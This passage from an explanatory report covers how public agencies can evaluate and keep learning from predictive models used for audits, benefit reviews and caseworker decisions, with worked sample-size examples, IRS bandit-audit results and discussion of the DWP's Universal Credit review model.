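Caseworkers' choices were very different from the system's recommendations, so prior agreement doesn't explain why they ignored it. Behncke and colleagues think they trusted their own judgement more, or feared that the system would later take decisions away from them. Some also had other goals. Only 25% of Swiss caseworkers said their main aim for low-skilled clients was a rapid return to work, which the law emphasises. About 40% said it was improving the client's personal situation, which the system did not try to predict.

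The trial clearly shows that giving caseworkers optional recommendations in this form changed nothing. It can't show whether the recommendations were good, because hardly any caseworkers followed them. Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers to comply during a pilot. That would test the recommendations properly, but an agency that later dropped the payments could expect the same result as in the Swiss trial.

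Trials of access also tend to assume that a score affects people only through an official's decision, as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) does. That assumption could fail in Wisconsin, where students told The Markup that a high-risk label was discouraging. A student who hears about the label may give up even if the school does nothing.

### Comparing two ways of choosing

To learn whether a model chooses better than staff, an agency has to act on both sets of choices, as Senegal's tax administration did. The main weakness of this design is that staff may not act on both sets equally. In Senegal, inspectors carried out fewer of the audits the algorithm chose than of those they chose themselves. Hiding who chose each case would reduce this problem.

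Evaluators can save a lot of money by auditing only firms that appear on one list but not the other. Suppose a model and a team of inspectors each pick 1,000 firms, and 800 firms are on both lists. Auditing those 800 can't show which list is better. The agency can compare the lists by auditing a random 100 of the 200 firms that only the model chose and a random 100 of the 200 that only the inspectors chose. If the model's firms owe $3,000 more on average, its full list is worth $600,000 more, because each list has 200 firms that the other lacks.

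### Roll-outs and strict caseworkers

Many agencies introduce a model without a lottery. If an agency starts using the model at different times in different offices, the later offices can serve as a comparison. Suppose injuries in one district fall from 50 to 40 after its agency adopts a model, while injuries in a district still waiting fall from 50 to 45. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, or five fewer injuries. Los Angeles County took almost five years to bring its child welfare model to all 19 offices, which would allow this kind of comparison as long as the early offices were not already improving faster than the later ones.

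A change that happens everywhere at once is harder to evaluate. Liu and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Albright of a Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011. The law required judges to consider defendants' risk scores and to release those with low or moderate scores without a financial bond, unless they gave a reason. Judges abruptly became more lenient, but the short-term increase in leniency was larger for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same risk level, by 30% at low risk and 62% at moderate risk. The sudden timing suggests that the law caused the change. But the law introduced the emphasis on scores and the presumption of release together, so the study can't show what effect the scores would have had alone. Liu and colleagues warn that wider reforms often accompany these tools, which makes success stories about falling jail populations hard to interpret.

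Officials who treat similar people differently offer another comparison. Swiss law sets out in some detail when to cut the benefits of people who don't look hard enough for work, yet Behncke and colleagues note that caseworkers apply it very differently. Suppose a strict caseworker penalises 30 of 100 jobseekers and a lenient one penalises 20 of 100 similar people. Six months later, 52 of the first group and 50 of the second have jobs. If nothing else differs, the ten extra penalties led to two extra jobs, so a penalty raised the chance of having a job by 20 percentage points for people only the strict caseworker would penalise.

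That assumption may not hold, because the strict caseworker may also pass on more vacancies, or managers may send her the clients who are hardest to place. The estimate also requires that she would penalise everyone the lenient caseworker would. Even then, it applies only to the ten people whom she alone would penalise, not to the 20 whom both would.

### How many cases a trial needs

The outcomes that agencies want to prevent are often rare, so trials need many cases. To compare two equal groups, an evaluator can use this formula:

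cases per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the outcome rates without and with the change being tested. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). If an action lowers the rate of serious harm from 5% to 4%, the trial needs about 6,700 cases per group, compared with about 900 if the action lowers the rate to 2.5%.

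A trial of access to a score may need many more cases than a trial of the action itself, because staff may not use the score. Suppose the action's full effect is to lower the outcome rate from 5% to 4%, but caseworkers open the score for only 37% of people, as in Switzerland. The average fall is then 0.37 percentage points, and the trial needs about 52,500 cases per group.

Randomising caseworkers instead of clients raises the required number of cases again, because clients of the same caseworker tend to have similar outcomes. If each caseworker has 100 clients and 2% of the variation in outcomes lies between caseworkers, the 6,700 cases needed per group become about 20,000. That requires 200 caseworkers per group, more than the Swiss trial had.

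Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test for outcome performativity that assigns predictions at random, and it needs just as many cases. For rates of 5% and 4%, their formula gives about 3,300 per group, but 80% power requires about twice as many. They use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with a given budget.

The paper's one real example is an online fashion shop that sometimes placed products on the page at random. The analysis treated a product's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome, and found an effect in the men's section but none in the women's. The men's effect was so small that samples of 100,000 detected it only about half the time.

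If a public agency used random predictions, it would audit or offer help at random, so this test is close to randomising the action. The test can show whether an effect is good for anyone only if the outcome is something the agency wants to change.

### When places are limited

All these calculations treat each case as separate, but cases compete when an agency has a fixed number of places. Suppose an employment office has 1,000 jobseekers and 100 places on a course, and each place creates 0.2 extra jobs. Evaluators show caseworkers the scores of a random half of the jobseekers.

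| | Places | Extra jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers with visible scores | 70 | 14 |
| Jobseekers with hidden scores | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

In the trial, people with visible scores get eight more jobs than the other half. But the office would have created 20 jobs without any scores, so the scores only moved places from one half to the other. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends randomising whole sites when staff compete for the same resources. If only some offices get the scores and each office has its own places, extra jobs can come only from better choices about who gets a place.

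Capacity can also change the effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) cites research in which the measured effect of a service depended on how many providers the trial recruited, because that determined each one's workload. A caseworker who can help ten flagged families may be unable to help any of them properly when assigned 50. An agency that expands a successful pilot without hiring more staff should expect a smaller effect.

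Staff can also carry lessons from one case to the next. In Colorado, teams saw scores for some families but not others. If seeing scores led them to think harder about family history in every case, the families with hidden scores would have benefited too, and the trial would have understated the effect.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) looked for this kind of influence in a trial that showed a judge the risk scores of randomly selected defendants. Across 1,891 cases on 274 hearing dates, the judge's decisions did not depend significantly on how many scores the judge had seen at the previous hearing. This suggests little day-to-day influence, but the test could miss a judge slowly learning from the scores over months.

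### Effects that fade or grow

A trial's result can depend on how long it runs. In Kentucky, people called in by the lottery earned $525 more than the others in the first three months and $344 more in the next three, but there was no clear difference after that. A six-month evaluation would have suggested that the programme raised earnings, when it had mostly brought forward a return to work. Some of the new jobs didn't last, and the share of people who stopped claiming and then started again was six percentage points higher among those called in.

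Other effects take years to appear. A high-risk label in eighth grade can't affect graduation until four years later. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned early warning systems to about half of 73 schools in the American Midwest. After one year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and low grades had not changed. Another trial in 41 schools reached similar conclusions after two years. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether more students graduated. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year trial of data-driven advising at Georgia State University in which graduation rose by seven points, but that result reflects the extra advice as well as the predictions.

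The way staff use a score also changes over time. They may trust a new score too much, learn when it is wrong, or stop opening it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* discusses trials in which staff start and stop using an algorithm at different, randomly assigned times. Evaluators can then compare new and experienced users in the same month, and check whether good habits last after the score is removed.

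Staggered starts leave no comparison group once the last office has adopted the model. If that happens two years after the first office started, the agency can't measure effects that take four years to appear.

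## How can an agency keep learning once its model is in use?

Once every office uses a model, most of an agency's new records describe cases the model picked. To keep learning, the agency has to explore by acting on some cases the model would not pick. These cases usually look like poor choices, and the agency has to keep spending resources on them to find out whether they are.

### What 50 audits buy

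In the tax example with two groups, the model put the evasion rate at 20% for group A and 15% for group B, so the agency sent all 1,000 audits to A and never learned that B's true rate was 30%. Suppose it now draws 50 of the 1,000 audits at random from group B. Examiners find about 15 evaders, which puts B at 30% with a standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) of 6.5 points:

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50) = 0.065

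The old 15% is more than two standard errors below the new estimate, so the agency has good reason to doubt it. But it can't yet be sure that B is worse than A, because A's 20% is only one and a half standard errors below. A second year of 50 audits would cut the standard error to 4.6 points and largely settle whether B is worse. About one time in 13, a draw of 50 would by bad luck contain ten evaders or fewer, and B would look no worse than A.

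If the model is right about B, the agency loses 2.5 detections a year out of 200 by moving 50 audits there. If B's rate is really 30%, the agency gains five detections right away and about 100 a year once it switches from auditing A to auditing B. An agency that was 90% sure of its model would still expect to make up the lost detections in the second year. After the switch, it should keep auditing a few members of group A, since evasion there may change too.

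### Balancing yield against learning

Machine-learning researchers call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts wants to play the best one found so far, but can find a better one only by trying the others.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested bandit methods on the IRS's random research audits from 2006 to 2014. The goal was to find as much unreported tax as possible while also estimating average misreporting among all taxpayers, which the IRS needs for its estimate of the "tax gap" between what people owe and what they pay. Each year a method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. Because the IRS had audited them all, the result of any choice was known. Every method began with two years of random choices, and audit results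 arrived a year late.

- The greedy method takes the returns with the highest predicted tax and never explores on purpose.
- The ε-greedy method does the same but picks a fixed share of returns at random.
- The optimistic method adds a bonus to returns whose predictions are uncertain.
- Adaptive bin sampling sorts returns into bins by predicted tax and draws by lot, more often from the higher bins. Every return keeps some chance of selection, and the agency knows what that chance is.

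| Method | Tax found | Average error (bias) of the misreporting estimate | Spread of the estimate (SD) | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| ε-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

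The greedy method found the most tax, though the differences among the first four are within the margin of error. On this evidence, exploration did not raise revenue. Henderson and colleagues think the mix of returns varied enough from year to year to give the greedy method varied experience anyway, but they warn that this may not hold in a larger population. The two random years probably helped too, because after 1,200 random audits the greedy method was unlikely to start with a mistake as large as the one about group B, which rested on 20 audits.

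The greedy method's estimate of average misreporting was off by about 16%. ε-greedy, which chose a tenth of the returns at random, cut that bias to 6%. Adaptive bin sampling was almost exactly right on average, but any single estimate could easily be a third too high or too low. If bias and spread count equally, ε-greedy did best, with a typical error of about 10%. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless regard biased estimates as unacceptable for many public purposes, partly because federal guidance has required statistically valid ones. Their case is strongest for figures that an agency averages over many years, because averaging shrinks random errors but not bias.

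The test was also easier than the IRS's real task. It allowed about one audit for every 20 returns, compared with one in 200 in practice, and it used old files, so taxpayers couldn't change their behaviour in response to a new method.

### Research audits chosen by AI

The IRS's research audits are a form of exploration, and the agency has been cutting them. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the sample fell from 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 to about 4,000 from 2017, as resources declined. To get more from fewer audits, the IRS began using AI models to choose which returns to audit. For tax year 2019 it drew 4,000 returns using the AI models and 4,000 using its traditional method, which picks at random within groups defined by features such as income and self-employment. It then dropped the traditional method.

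The IRS's new method selects two samples of returns to audit. For the first sample, of 1,500 returns, models group returns by how much an audit might reveal about kinds of error that recent research audits have rarely found. The IRS then draws at random from each group, so every return has some chance of selection. The second sample consists of 2,500 returns that the IRS's models predict will produce large tax changes.

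Only the 1,500 are exploration. The 2,500 are closer to the greedy method and provide little information about returns the models rate as safe. The IRS uses research audits to update the models that select ordinary audits. If analysts pooled the two samples without correcting for how the IRS chose them, they would bring back the selective labels that random audits were meant to avoid.

The smaller sample also provides less information about some groups. It used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit and now includes fewer than 500. For an error rate near 50%, that widens the margin of error from about two points to more than four. Officials hope to fill such gaps with ordinary audits. This will work only if they can account for why the IRS selected each one.

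GAO's main criticism was that the IRS had not fully documented the models. No set of documents contained everything an analyst needed to run them. The finished documents told analysts to split the data first but not how to split it. Officials explained that they considered the redesign a pilot. GAO also found that the IRS had gone ahead with the new method before fully evaluating it and had no written plan for judging whether it worked.

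The IRS has since fixed much of its documentation of the models, and by August 2025 GAO had closed three of its recommendations on the subject. The IRS also wrote an evaluation plan in October 2024, but one part of the approach was still in development. In May 2025, officials said they had paused work on a process for validating the models because of competing priorities.

The plan compares no-change rates, the size of tax changes, and how well each method predicted its no-change audits. The third measure suits a research sample. The first two favour the 2,500 high-yield returns, although an exploratory audit that finds no error can be as informative as one that finds a large error.

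### What the agency has to record

An agency can learn from exploration only if it keeps records that most case-management systems were not built to hold.

| Record | Why the agency needs it |
|---|---|
| The score and the model version, at the time of the decision | Retraining overwrites old scores, and nobody can reliably reconstruct them |
| The chance that the agency would select the case | Analysts need it to weight the results |
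| The action staff took, its date, and any override | In Senegal, inspectors never started many of the audits on the list |
| Later outcomes for cases nobody acted on | Without them, there is nothing to compare the selected cases with |

The chance of selection is easy to forget, but an agency needs it to estimate evasion correctly. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100,000 returns, and the agency examines 950 from A and 50 from B. It finds 190 evaders in A and 15 in B, a raw evasion rate of 20.5%. But each return in A had a 0.95% chance of selection and so represents about 105 returns, while each return in B had a 0.05% chance and represents 2,000. Weighting the results this way gives 20,000 evaders in A and 30,000 in B, or 25% of all taxpayers, which corrects for the uneven sampling. Weighting cannot help if a group had no chance of selection.

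An agency has to learn the outcomes of unselected cases from a source other than the action itself. Hospital records provided these outcomes in Colorado's child welfare trial, and later tax returns can provide them for audits.

### Objections to choosing people by lot

Random audits can burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the test by Henderson and colleagues, more than half of purely random audits led to no change. Some reviews also harm people. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) reports a woman's account of how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) repeatedly reviewed her Universal Credit claim, although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. A randomly chosen review could do the same harm.

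But a policy without exploration also burdens honest people, and may burden more of them. When the agency audits only group A, 800 of its 1,000 audits each year reach honest taxpayers. After it learns that honest taxpayers are a smaller share of group B and switches to auditing that group, the number falls to 700. The 50 exploratory audits reach about 35 honest people, compared with 40 for the audits they replace.

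Agencies can reduce the harm of random checks by limiting how often the same person can be selected, starting with a light check, and letting staff exempt people whom a review would endanger. Staff should record each exemption, because the results no longer cover those people. Even with these safeguards, sending child protection investigators to families at random is hard to defend, since an investigation can end in a child's removal.

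Withholding help by lottery raises a different objection, that someone who needs help goes without it for the sake of research. When there are too few places, some people will go without anyway, and a lottery gives those with equal claims an equal chance. But a lottery is hard to justify when staff have good reason to think one person needs the help far more than another.

Randomising only near the cut-off avoids most such cases. Suppose an employment office has 100 course places each year. It gives 80 to the jobseekers with the highest scores and allocates the other 20 by lottery among the next 40. These 40 have similar scores, so the office loses little by choosing among them at random. After five years it can compare 100 people who won a place with 100 who didn't, which is enough to detect a rise in employment from 40% to 60%, but not a much smaller one.

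The office could also vary the cut-off. Li and colleagues propose measuring how a policy affects the data by running slightly altered versions alongside it, one for each number in the policy. An agency with a single cut-off of 70% would need only one altered version, such as a 68% cut-off in a few districts.

Both approaches miss large mistakes. If a model gives a dangerous household one of its lowest scores, that household will never come near the cut-off. Randomising access to the score, as in Colorado, is gentler still, because staff decide every case and nobody receives or loses an action directly by lot. But it doesn't lead anyone to check the households that staff leave alone. To learn about those, an agency needs outside records or the lightest possible check on a small random sample.

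### Universal Credit reviews in Britain

The DWP is testing an AI model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November. Universal Credit is Britain's main working-age benefit. These Targeted Case Reviews look for overpayments and underpayments as well as fraud, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*.

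In October a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. That wording does not rule out a model that chooses claims for review, and a review can turn up suspected fraud.

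The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, has already questioned the department about an older model. That one flags risky requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. The committee concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", as Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* relates. The department's own analysis later found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

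After a hearing in December 2025, DWP told the committee that the advances model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after a review. The figure doesn't show how many of those requests staff would have rejected without the model, or how much fraud the model missed. The department put fraud in advances at between nothing and £60 million for 2024–25, and Beyond the Vote (2026) notes that the department had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure it. That range is too wide to show whether the model was stopping most of the fraud or very little. In July 2026 the department sent the committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness, listed in the committee's record as DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

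The test of the review model could run into the same difficulty. If the department reviews claims chosen by the model alongside claims chosen by its existing method, it can learn which set contains more errors per review. Reviewers should not know which method chose a claim.

The department also needs to review a random sample of the claims the model doesn't pick, because otherwise it can't tell how many errors the model misses. Suppose the model picks 100,000 of a million claims and reviewers find errors in 30% of them. They also review a random 1,000 of the other 900,000 claims and estimate that 10% of that group contain errors, give or take two points. The model has then found 30,000 incorrect claims and missed about 90,000, a recall of about 25%.

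Even a well-designed comparison of error rates would not measure the distress that reviews cause. To measure that, the department would have to follow up with claimants, including those whose claims were correct. To learn whether a review prevents later errors, it would also have to track similar claims that it did not review. If the model is trained mainly on overpayments, it may miss people who are paid too little.

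The Cabinet Office's *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (2026), published a month before news of the test, advises government teams to write a test plan, choose how to measure success, and use the results to decide whether to continue, change course, pause or stop. A useful plan for the review model would state beforehand what share of incorrect claims the model must find, and how much burden on people with correct claims would justify stopping.
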